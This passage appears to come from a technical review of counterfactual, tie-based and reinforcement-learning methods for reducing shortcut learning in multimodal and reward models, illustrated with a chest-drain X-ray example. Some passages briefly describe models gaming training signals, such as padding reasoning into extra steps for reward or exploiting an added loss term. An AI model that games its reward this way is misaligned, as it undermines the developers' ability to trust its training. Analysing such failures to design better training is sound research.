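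| MM-Eureka | 34.0% | 29.0% | 21.3% | 44.0% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| ThinkLite | 30.7% | 30.3% | 18.7% | 41.7% | 40.0% | 38.0% |

RC-DPO's reductions are much larger than C3PO's, but the results aren't directly comparable. MM-Eureka and ThinkLite start about 10 points higher in the C3PO experiments, so the test or its set-up must have differed. C3PO's smallest improvement, 1.7 points on R1-Onevision, amounts to about five of the 300 responses and could easily be chance. Its results on yes-or-no questions are more consistent. On the standard POPE questions, for instance, MM-Eureka's accuracy rose from 84.12% to 86.22%.

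In C3PO, the ordinary DPO loss, which treats the chain and answer as one item, contributes more than the loss on the chain alone, although RC-DPO started from the premise that whole-response training neglects the chain. Fang and colleagues removed parts of C3PO one at a time on a model called Orsta-R1, which invented objects in 40.7% of its responses before training and 35.3% after training with the full method. The figure was 37.3% without the loss on chains alone, 37.0% without the induced chains, and 39.7% without the ordinary DPO loss.

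## How does a model learn what to ignore?

A model has to learn which changes should affect its answer and which shouldn't. It is *sensitive* to a feature if its answer changes when the feature changes, and *invariant* to the feature if its answer stays the same. For the question "Is there a pneumothorax?", a good model is sensitive to the state of the lung and invariant to the chest drain. In the earlier example, swapping "lung opacity" for "opacity" changed the diagnosis. This was a failure of invariance, although CPO responds to it with pairs that train sensitivity.

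Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define the second property formally in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification*. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if some feature $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with all else held fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability 1,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all values } z, z'.$$

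The useful choice of $Z$ is the drain's appearance in the picture, which an editor can change without touching the lung. The doctor's decision to insert the drain would not work as $Z$, because it also affects the lung. Suppose a drain has let a collapsed lung expand again, so the right answer for this X-ray is now no. If the doctor had not inserted the drain, the lung would still be collapsed and the right answer would be yes. A model invariant to that decision would get one of the two X-rays wrong.

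### Four versions of one X-ray

Combining the two edits gives four versions of the X-ray, shown in the table below. Repainting the lung changes the row and the correct answer, while adding or erasing the drain changes only the column. The numbers are scores from an imaginary model that outputs yes when the score is positive. The score starts at −2.5, and the model adds 2 for a collapsed lung and 3 for a drain.

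| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Lung collapsed | Right answer yes; score +2.5 | Right answer yes; score −0.5 |
| Lung expanded | Right answer no; score +0.5 | Right answer no; score −2.5 |

The model gets the top right and bottom left versions wrong because it gives the drain more weight than the lung. Its score still falls by 2 whenever the editor repaints a collapsed lung as expanded, with or without a drain. A loss that only compares scores before and after a lung edit, as mDPO's image term does for a fixed answer, can increase the weight on the lung but has no effect on the weight on the drain, because the drain adds the same amount to both scores. If the lung's weight rose to 5 and the starting score fell to −4, the model would get all four versions right with the drain's weight still at 3. The drain could still decide the answer when the edge of the lung is faint, which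 is when the shortcut does the most harm.

If training uses only drain edits and requires the same answer before and after each edit, the weight on the drain falls to zero, but nothing trains the model to use the lung. A model that always answers yes, as LLaVA-Med-7B did whenever it gave an answer, satisfies this requirement.

Ordinary preference pairs can meet both requirements if they cover all four versions equally often, because the drain then no longer helps predict the chosen answer. This works for features of the image, but irrelevant features of the answers need another kind of pair.

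### A loss for "equally good"

Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and a chest drain. When asked whether the lung has collapsed, a model could answer "Yes, the lung has pulled away from the chest wall", with or without adding "and a chest drain is in place". Both versions answer the question equally well. But developers must mark one answer in a preference pair as chosen, and the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows. Training therefore teaches the model either to mention drains or to avoid mentioning them, depending on which answer was chosen.

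A tie pair consists of two items that differ only in an irrelevant feature and count as equally good. Its loss averages the two possible labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss is lowest at $m=0$, where it is 0.69, and rises to 0.81 at $m=\pm1$ and 1.55 at $m=\pm3$, so it penalises any preference between the two answers. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the same loss that a model that ignored the images had on the drugs-and-suitcase pairs.

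One could build a tie from two images as well. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the X-ray with and without the drain, and put

$$m=\big[\hat r(x_1,\text{yes})-\hat r(x_1,\text{no})\big]-\big[\hat r(x_2,\text{yes})-\hat r(x_2,\text{no})\big]$$

into the tie loss. Training then penalises the model if the drain changes how strongly it prefers yes to no. Each bracket compares two answers under one image, so the normalising terms $Z$ cancel.

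*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses ties between answers without changing the DPO loss. A coin toss decides which answer in each tie is labelled the winner, so the loss equals the tie loss on average. Always labelling the same kind of answer as the winner would create a new bias.

The wording feature described earlier pointed to the chosen answer in 90% of pairs and had a best margin of 2.2. Adding more pairs from the same source leaves both numbers unchanged, but adding ties lowers them, because the feature points to the winner in only half of the ties. With one tie for every three ordinary pairs, the feature points to the winner in 80% of all pairs, and the best margin falls to $\log 4$, about 1.4. With as many ties as ordinary pairs, the margin falls to about 0.85. Ties don't directly weaken what the model has learned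 about relevant content, because that content is the same in both answers.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general version for models whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, assuming small margins. They find that an irrelevant feature can gain weight in two ways. It may be more common in chosen answers, as in the calculation above, or it may vary together with a relevant feature, even if it favours neither side on average. Both depend on how the data are distributed, so more data of the same kind won't eliminate the error that appears when the correlation shifts.

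In a test of this, language models chose between invented hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and rating, while building age, lobby size and similar details were only correlated with quality in the training data. Models trained with ordinary DPO chose the better hotel 92.3% of the time on data similar to the training data, but only 64.2% of the time when the correlation was reversed. Adding ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to 86.7% and left accuracy on similar data almost unchanged at 92.4%.

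In real data, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good. A reply to a comment on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the paper, concedes that ties can't take a model beyond the best quality signal available for building them. If the judges like long answers, they will call a long mediocre answer equal to a short good one, and training on that tie will keep some of the bias towards length.

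### Crome: an irrelevant question turns a pair into a tie

Moya and colleagues knew which hotel details were irrelevant. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models that doesn't need a list of the shortcuts.

A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, first lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing the rest as little as possible. Each original and its rewrite form an ordinary preference pair, which Srivastava and colleagues call a causal pair and use to train sensitivity to the quality that was changed.

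To teach invariance, Crome places two answers under an unrelated question. Suppose one answer explains photosynthesis clearly and at length, while the other is short and muddled. Both are useless under a question about tax returns, so the pair becomes a tie, which gives the reward model no basis for preferring the longer one. Some of these "neutral" pairs are made by rewriting an answer, so they also cover features, such as length, that change by accident when the language model improves an answer.

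Training keeps mainly the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, and adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\!\!\sum_{\text{original, causal}}\!\!\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{neutral}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards and $\lambda$ is 1. The second sum is the tie loss.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of text preferences, and tested them on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two answers. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also labels answers to other questions as ties. "Pairwise" models judge two answers together, and "separate" models score each one alone.

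| Reward model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, separate | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, separate | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety and reasoning questions. With the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1% on safety and from 87.3% to 94.4% on reasoning. On the harder chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

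reWordBench tests invariance more directly by altering test items without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The benchmark wasn't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description with advice from its creators. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B model trained with Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM, so changes that preserved meaning still caused many errors.

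The neutral pairs contribute, because every version of Crome that included some kind of tie beat the version with causal pairs alone. Ties made with irrelevant questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Another kind did better on reWordBench. For these ties, the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one but keeps the rejected answer's style. This may be because a reward model trained on ties with irrelevant questions can learn to score all off-topic answers equally and still favour long answers when both are on topic. Matching the content prevents this, but only to the extent that the rewrite succeeds.

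### Choosing which ties to train on

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same reward, because the tie loss is then at its minimum. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to choose a small number of ties from a large pool.

They make each candidate tie by changing the irrelevant features of a preferred answer. Let $d_j$ be the difference in those features for tie $j$, and $m_j$ the margin that a DPO-trained model gives one version over the other. In their simplified model, the gradient of the tie loss is

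$$g_j=\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)d_j.$$

It acts only on the weights of irrelevant features, and it grows with the size of the margin before levelling off. What matters in the end is how far the tie reduces the model's reliance on those features. Moya and colleagues measure this reliance by $E$, the mean square of the part of the margin that comes from irrelevant features. Adding tie $j$ with a small weight lowers $E$ in proportion to

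$$A_j=\frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle\nabla_s E,\;K_s^{-1}d_j\big\rangle,$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $\nabla_s E$ shows how $E$ changes with the weights of the irrelevant features, and $K_s$ measures how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in those weights. $A_j$ can be negative, so some ties make the reliance worse. The values for different ties add up as long as their total weight is small, which makes the ties with the largest $A_j$ the best set of a given size.

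Calculating $A_j$ for a language model takes a lot of compute. Ranking ties by the absolute value of $m_j$ takes less, because it requires only running the trained and reference models on each answer. If the differences $d_j$ follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary data, the average $A_j$ among ties with margin $m_j$ is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$. This always increases with the size of the margin, so no other ranking based on margins alone does better on average.

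For the language-model experiments, they first trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 ordinary pairs and used it to score 2,000 candidate ties. They then went back to the original model and trained it on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties. One task was a new version of the hotel test. In the other, the safer of two answers was always better, but usually also contained more blue diamond emojis. The table gives accuracy when the correlation is reversed and when the irrelevant features carry no information.

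| Task | Correlation in the test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels | None | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis | Reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis | None | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored 30.5% when the correlation was reversed and 73.4% when there was no correlation. The tests with no correlation are useful because a model that had learned to penalise emojis would do well on the reversed test while still relying on them. On data like the training data, training with all 2,000 ties left hotel accuracy almost unchanged but lowered emoji accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is natural when a model stops using a feature that predicts the right answer on such data.

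Restarting from the original model mattered. When training instead continued from the model already trained on ordinary pairs, hotel accuracy with no correlation rose to 86.9% after all 2,000 ties, but the mean squared margin between answers that should have been equal also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. With a restart from the original model, the margin measure fell to 0.5. Better accuracy on a shifted test therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

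All of these experiments and the main experiments on Crome use text or artificial data. Neither paper shows whether ties help a model that takes images. Margin selection could also go wrong with edited X-rays. If an editor removes a drain and accidentally blurs the edge of the collapsed lung, a model that reads the lung properly will give the two versions different scores. That large margin would put the failed edit near the top of the ranking, and training on it would teach the model to ignore the lung. This problem didn't arise in the hotel and emoji tasks because the software could change the irrelevant features exactly.

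### Giving less weight to fragile preferences

Harmless edits can also show which ordinary pairs to trust less. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to change the formatting, length or tone of the chosen answer while keeping its main content. They then measure how far each edit moves the reward model's margin. With $m$ for the original margin and $m_k$ for the margin after edit $k$, a pair with $K$ edits has the sensitivity score

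$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k|+\mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[m_k<0],$$

and its loss is multiplied by $w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$. The second part of the score is a penalty for edits after which the model prefers the rejected answer, and $\mu$ sets its size.

For example, suppose a pair has a margin of 1.2, and two edits lower it to 1.0 and 0.8. The average change is 0.3, so the weight is 0.7. Another pair has a margin of 0.5, which the edits lower to 0.1 and −0.3. The average change is 0.6 and half of the edits reverse the preference, so with $\mu=0.5$ the score is 0.85 and the weight is only 0.15. DynaCF never uses the edited answers as training examples. It only reduces the influence of pairs that seem to encourage a preference based on style, whereas ties penalise that preference.

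Liu and colleagues trained two text reward models on the HelpSteer3 dataset. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, DynaCF raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 69.0% to 73.1% overall, and from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hardest comparisons. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 72.2% to 74.2% overall. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B's overall score barely changed, from 67.9% to 68.0%.

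The timing of the scores mattered. The smaller model's RM-Bench accuracy fell to 66.4%, below ordinary training, when the scores were computed once before training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and only repeated updates beat ordinary training. Scores from a reward model that hasn't yet learned a shortcut can't identify the pairs that will encourage it.

One weakness of the formula is that it uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. Suppose the model has learned to prefer elaborate formatting, and the chosen answer in some pair is plainer than the rejected one. Training on this pair corrects the shortcut, but if an edit to the chosen answer's style raises the margin a lot, DynaCF still counts the pair as fragile and reduces its weight. The reweighting by Li and colleagues favours pairs that a text-only model gets wrong, so it would tend to increase this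 pair's weight. Liu and colleagues haven't tested their method on multimodal reward models, where the harmless edits would have to include changes to images.

### Ignoring the sound or ignoring the picture

MoD-DPO, a method for audio-visual models, combines both requirements. If a user asks which instrument is playing in a video, the answer should depend on the sound, so the model should be sensitive to changes in the audio and invariant to changes in the picture. If the user asks what colour the instrument is, the roles of audio and picture are reversed.

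A generic way to write this, which is simpler than MoD-DPO's own loss, uses the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after each change. With $a$ for the relevant audio, $v$ for the irrelevant picture, $q$ for the question, and a prime for the altered version, the two extra terms are

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v',q)\big)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a',v,q)\big).$$

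The first term penalises the model if altering the picture changes its answers. The second term rewards the model if altering the sound changes its answers, but doesn't specify what the new answers should be. A model could satisfy the second term by giving a different wrong answer each time, so this term needs a limit and a preference loss alongside it to keep the answers correct.

The invariance term can also train a model to ignore useful evidence. When a recording is noisy, for example, seeing a violin is reasonable evidence about which instrument is playing, but a model trained to ignore the picture couldn't use it. For the chest drain, altering a whole modality is too coarse because the drain and the lung are in the same image. Separating their effects requires edits within the image, one that changes the lung and another that changes only the drain.

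## How are counterfactuals used in reinforcement learning with sampled answers?

DPO needs both items of a pair before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning with sampled answers, the model writes several answers to each question during training. Software then assigns each answer a reward, usually by checking it against a known correct answer. Methods can use counterfactuals in the training images, in an extra term in the objective, or in a reward for the reasoning.

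### Four answers to one question

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method of this kind. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, gives each answer $o_i$ a reward $R_i$, and turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

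Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and the model answers "Is there a pneumothorax?" four times. It answers yes once based on the edge of the lung, yes once based on the drain, and no twice. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Normalising the rewards gives each yes an advantage of +1 and each no an advantage of −1, so the answer based on the drain is reinforced as much as the one based on the lung. A yes guessed without using the image would also get +1. If all four answers had been yes, every advantage would have been 0 and the reward would have provided no training signal.

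With $\rho_i$ for the probability of $o_i$ under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon_l,\,1+\epsilon_h)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Clipping limits each update. With $\epsilon_h=0.3$, making a good answer more probable stops increasing the objective once the answer is 1.3 times as probable as when the model generated it. The last term keeps the model close to a reference model, as in DPO.

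### Learning geometry from grey images

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (*Same Reward, Different Skills*, 2026) tested whether rewarding right answers teaches a model to use images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems and varied only what came with each question. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems with their images and 6.8% without. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

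| Shown during training | Gain, tested with images | Gain, tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Text describing the image | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Plain grey image | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training on grey images produced about half of the gain from training on real ones, and nearly four fifths with the 7-billion-parameter model. Learning the answer format doesn't explain this, because the proportion was also about half on questions where the model already gave a readable answer before training. The improved models still needed images at test time. They had apparently become better at using visual information they could already extract, an improvement that doesn't require visual information during training. This resembles the earlier result in which DPO worked about as well without images.

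Longer training on real images could even harm the model's visual perception. After 400 training steps that also updated the image encoder, accuracy on the geometry problems had risen to about 44%. But the share of plot pairs for which the model found a named point and read its coordinate correctly in both plots had fallen from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues then changed the data without changing GRPO. They drew plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In one pair, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in one plot and (6, −1) in the other, so the answer changes from −1 to 6. Other pairs change the plot but not the answer, which trains the model to ignore changes that don't affect the answer.

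On new plots with more points than any in training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. Accuracy dropped to zero when grey images replaced the test plots. A model trained on grey images for 30 steps barely improved, even when tested with real plots. Adding a caption that answered the training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds, which supports the idea that models learn to use the image only when the reward requires it. However, these plots are artificial, so software can compute the correct answer for every altered version, whereas ordinary photographs and X-rays don't come with altered versions whose answers are known.

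### CFPO: hiding what the model attended to

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) presented CounterFactual Policy Optimization (*CFPO*) at the machine-learning conference ICML. The method creates the counterfactual inside the model by changing what the question's tokens receive from the image, without editing the image or the words of the question.

In each attention layer, every token collects information from other tokens as a weighted average, $Z=\mathcal{A}V$. The matrix $\mathcal{A}$ holds the weights, and $V$ holds a vector of content for each token. CFPO takes the weights that the question's tokens give to the image's tokens and marks those more than two standard deviations above the mean. For the marked links, it replaces the content with $\overline V$, the average over all image tokens:

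$$Z_{\mathrm{cf}}=\big(\mathcal{A}\odot(1-M)\big)V+\big(\mathcal{A}\odot M\big)\overline V,$$

where $M$ is 1 for marked links and 0 elsewhere. If the word "pneumothorax" gives a fifth of its attention to one patch of the X-ray, it still does so, but it receives an average patch in return. By the definition in the paper's appendix, $M$ covers only the question's tokens. The answer's tokens could then still read the original patch directly, which would make the model only partly blind.

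The software computes the probability of each sampled answer with $Z$ and with $Z_{\mathrm{cf}}$. Write $r$ for the first divided by the second. The regularisation term and the full objective are

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cf}}\approx r-\log r-1,$$

$$J_{\mathrm{CFPO}}=\mathbb{E}\,\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(\hat J_{\mathrm{clip}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{ref}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cf}}-\eta\log\pi_\theta(o_i)\big),$$

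where $\hat J_{\mathrm{clip}}$ is GRPO's clipped term. Training maximises $J$, so the minus sign before $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ holds the model near the reference, while the plus sign before $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cf}}$ pushes its normal predictions away from its partly blind ones. The final term discourages overconfidence and keeps the sampled answers varied.

CFPO can also extend DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model and keeps only groups containing both right and wrong answers. With GRPO, Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.02 and leave out the final term. With DAPO, they set $\gamma$ to 0.01 and include it.

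The added term only loosely measures how well the model uses the image. It is 0 at $r=1$ and 0.31 at $r=2$, but also 0.19 at $r=0.5$, where hiding the evidence has made the answer *more* probable. It applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. An image can also contain two good pieces of evidence, in which case hiding one should change little, although the lay summary of *CFPO* describes a model that gives the same answer without the crucial details as "just guessing".

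The chest drain example shows a more serious weakness. CFPO hides whatever the model already attends to. If the model attends to the drain, hiding it makes "yes" less probable, and the term rewards the model for depending on the drain. Yu and colleagues claim that CFPO also corrects attention to irrelevant features, but nothing in the term identifies which features are relevant. The term counteracts the language prior but could strengthen a visual shortcut.

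### CFPO's gains and their cost

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 38,870 questions with checkable answers, sampling five answers to each. They tested it on five benchmarks of real-world images and five of mathematics and logic. The closest competing method is PAPO, from *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which masks random patches of the input image and also rewards a change in the model's predictions.

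| Training | Real-world average | Mathematics average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.18% | 26.20% | 29.69% |
| GRPO | 60.02% | 47.73% | 53.88% |
| PAPO with GRPO | 60.55% | 48.62% | 54.59% |
| CFPO with GRPO | 60.98% | 49.61% | 55.30% |
| DAPO | 61.75% | 49.45% | 55.60% |
| PAPO with DAPO | 61.69% | 52.78% | 57.24% |
| CFPO with DAPO | 63.25% | 53.72% | 58.49% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.17% over GRPO and 6.25% over DAPO are relative. In percentage points, CFPO leads GRPO by 1.42 and DAPO by 2.89. It leads PAPO by 0.71 points when both use GRPO and by 1.25 when both use DAPO. On POPE, a yes-or-no test for invented objects, accuracy rose from 87.09% to 87.92% with GRPO and from 88.37% to 88.46% with DAPO. The gains on mathematics were larger than those on POPE.

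With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CFPO averaged 63.43% against PAPO's 62.30% and scored higher on seven of the ten benchmarks. With Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, on a different set of nine benchmarks, it outscored GRPO by 9.08 points, several times its lead in the main experiment. The GRPO and PAPO scores come from the earlier PAPO study, so differences in testing may account for some of this larger lead.

In the ablations, the score depended on the method of altering the marked content and on the threshold. Replacing the content with the average image token gave 55.30%, adding noise gave 55.01%, and using the average text token gave 53.87%, no better than GRPO. Moving the threshold to one or three standard deviations lowered the score to 54.62% and 54.38%, respectively. These comparisons use the same benchmarks as the main results, so the scores may overstate how well the chosen settings work.

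With DAPO, CFPO scored 57.38% without the entropy term (the final term of the objective) and 58.49% with it. Yu and colleagues don't report DAPO with the entropy term alone, so it is unclear how much of CFPO's 2.89-point lead comes from the counterfactual. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.02 without the entropy term lowered the score to 56.37%, and the model's answers lost variety late in training.

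In one printed example, the models were asked how many colours a pictured flag would have without yellow. The GRPO and PAPO models answered six, drawing on prior knowledge of a seven-colour rainbow flag. The CFPO model counted six colours in the picture and correctly answered five. In another example, the CFPO model correctly answered that two slices of pizza would remain if half were eaten, but its reasoning included the claim that all the slices had been taken out, which is a reason for caution.

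CFPO lengthened each training step from 650 to 1,002 seconds with GRPO and from 735 to 1,099 seconds with DAPO, and it needed nearly 10 GB more memory. Most of the delay occurs because CFPO changes individual attention links, so it can't use fast, ready-made attention code. Yu and colleagues expect custom code to reduce this delay.

### Rewarding the findings in the reasoning

*CheXPO-v2* (Liang, An and colleagues, 2025) rewards the content of the reasoning as well as the answer. Like the original CheXPO, it trains on chest X-ray questions with explanations by GPT-4o, but it uses GRPO instead of DPO.

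Software extracts the entities from each reasoning chain, such as anatomy, disorders and devices. It also extracts three relations between them: one entity is located at another, suggests another or modifies another. It does the same for GPT-4o's explanation of the same case and measures the overlap. The "knowledge graph" in the reward is therefore a summary of one reference explanation, and not a general store of medical facts. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the model's entities and $\mathcal{E}^*$ for the reference's, the entity reward is

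$$R_{\mathrm{ent}}=\frac{|\mathcal{E}\cap\mathcal{E}^*|}{|\mathcal{E}\cup\mathcal{E}^*|}.$$

Suppose the reference contains a chest tube, the right lung and its apex, and the model's output contains a chest tube, the right lung and a pneumothorax. They share two of four distinct entities, so the entity reward $R_{\mathrm{ent}}$ is 0.5. The relation reward $R_{\mathrm{rel}}$ has the same form, and the total reward is $R_{\mathrm{ans}}+0.5R_{\mathrm{ent}}+0.5R_{\mathrm{rel}}$.

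The overlap reward can score any chain the model writes, whereas an altered pair covers only two given texts. It also penalises findings the model leaves out as well as ones it invents. But it never changes the X-ray, so it doesn't show whether a finding in the chain was based on the image. It also penalises true findings that GPT-4o didn't mention. None of the three relations expresses absence, so "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" might earn similar scores, depending on how the extraction software treats "no".

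The experiments started from Phi-4-multimodal after SFT and sampled eight answers per question. The table's last column shows the share of all questions where the answer was right and GPT-4o judged the reasoning correct.

| Training | Right answer | Right answer and correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 44.0% |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| GRPO, entity and relation rewards only | 77.8% | 47.0% |
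| GRPO, all three rewards | 82.8% | 48.7% |

Rewarding only the answer improved the answers but worsened the reasoning. Adding the other two rewards prevented that decline, but mostly preserved the quality of the reasoning rather than improving it. Among right answers, the share with correct reasoning was about 59% after SFT, 52% with the answer reward alone and 59% with all three. GPT-4o judged the reasoning and also wrote the reference explanations, so it may favour reasoning that resembles its own.

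These runs used 1,000 questions, chosen to balance the question types and focus on questions that were hard for the model. Choosing questions at random instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, to 77.2%, while leaving out the reasoning rewards lowered it by 2.3 points. Accuracy reached 86.0% with 5,000 questions.

### Disturbing a step of text-only reasoning

Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization (GC²PO) scores individual reasoning steps without a reference explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it for text-only language models in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*. In a preliminary experiment, they sorted solutions to mathematics and coding problems by whether the reasoning and the answer were correct. A reward based only on the answer can't distinguish sound solutions from lucky guesses, which reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Two models built to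 grade reasoning steps also scored lucky guesses about as highly as sound solutions.

In GC²PO, the model marks where each step of its reasoning begins and ends. The software takes the model's internal representation $u$ at the end of a step, adds random noise to get $\tilde u$, and compares the probabilities of the possible answers before and after, $q$ and $\tilde q$. Averaged over several draws of noise, the stability score is

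$$S_{\mathrm{sta}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q-\tilde q\|^2}{\tau}\right)\right].$$

With $\tau=1$ and two possible answers, a shift from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.98, while a reversal to 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.49. The idea is that answers based on sound reasoning should change little under a small disturbance, but answers based on a confident shortcut can be just as stable. For example, a model that infers pneumothorax from the presence of a drain may also keep its answer under noise.

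To stop the model from writing empty steps that are trivially stable, Wang and colleagues add an expressiveness score, which is the average of $\|\tilde u\|^2/\|u\|^2$ apart from a small constant. They scale the noise to the length of $u$, with standard deviation $\alpha\|u\|/\sqrt d$ in each of its $d$ dimensions. The average is therefore $1+\alpha^2$ whatever the step contains, so the score can't be used to separate informative steps from empty ones.

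Each step receives a reward of $0.8\,(S_{\mathrm{sta}}+0.9\,S_{\mathrm{exp}})$, and a right answer adds 1 to the total for the chain. The method then averages over tokens, discarding a few extreme values. Without that trimming, a chain with a stability of 0.9 and an expressiveness of 1 at every step would receive 1.44 per step. A wrong answer in eight steps would total 11.5 before division by the length, and a right answer in four steps, each twice as long, would total 6.8. A model can therefore increase its reward by splitting its reasoning into more steps.

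On six mathematics benchmarks, GC²PO beat GRPO with all three models in the main table. Its averages were 63.9% against GRPO's 60.7% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, 55.9% against 52.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 71.8% against 69.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It used about 1.2 times as much computing as GRPO and produced shorter solutions.

### Sampled answers or fixed pairs?

GRPO trains on the current model's own errors, so the examples change as the model improves. In CPO, Med-PaLM wrote the false reports in advance, and the model being trained might never have made those mistakes. DPO can also use a model's own errors, as the original CheXPO does, but those errors become outdated unless the developers collect new ones.

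Reinforcement learning with sampled answers needs answers that software can check. *CheXPO-v2* uses exact matching for short answers, which wouldn't work for a full radiology report. Training on fixed pairs needs only a judgement about which text is better. It can also teach a model something it almost never gets right. If a model answers correctly 2% of the time, a group of five sampled answers contains a correct one in only about 10% of cases. In the other groups every answer is wrong, so the answer reward is the same for all of them and the model can't learn from it.

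Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, argue for DPO partly because it needs less computation than GRPO. Their method, VIGIL, adds a loss that makes the chosen answer more probable when the text can attend to the image than when that attention is blocked. They argue that GRPO would need extra "blind" answers to make the same comparison. CFPO avoids this by recalculating the probabilities of answers it has already sampled, but that still lengthens each step by about half, on top of the time spent sampling.

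With either method, a model may satisfy the added term without using the image better. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* found that using a completely black image as the counterfactual encouraged the model to attend to the image "regardless of its content" and made it more likely to exploit the added term. Masking 60% to 80% of the image worked best. In *VC-OPD* (2026), which trains a small model on its own answers with guidance from a larger one, using unrelated images as counterfactuals did much worse than hiding or blurring parts of the original.

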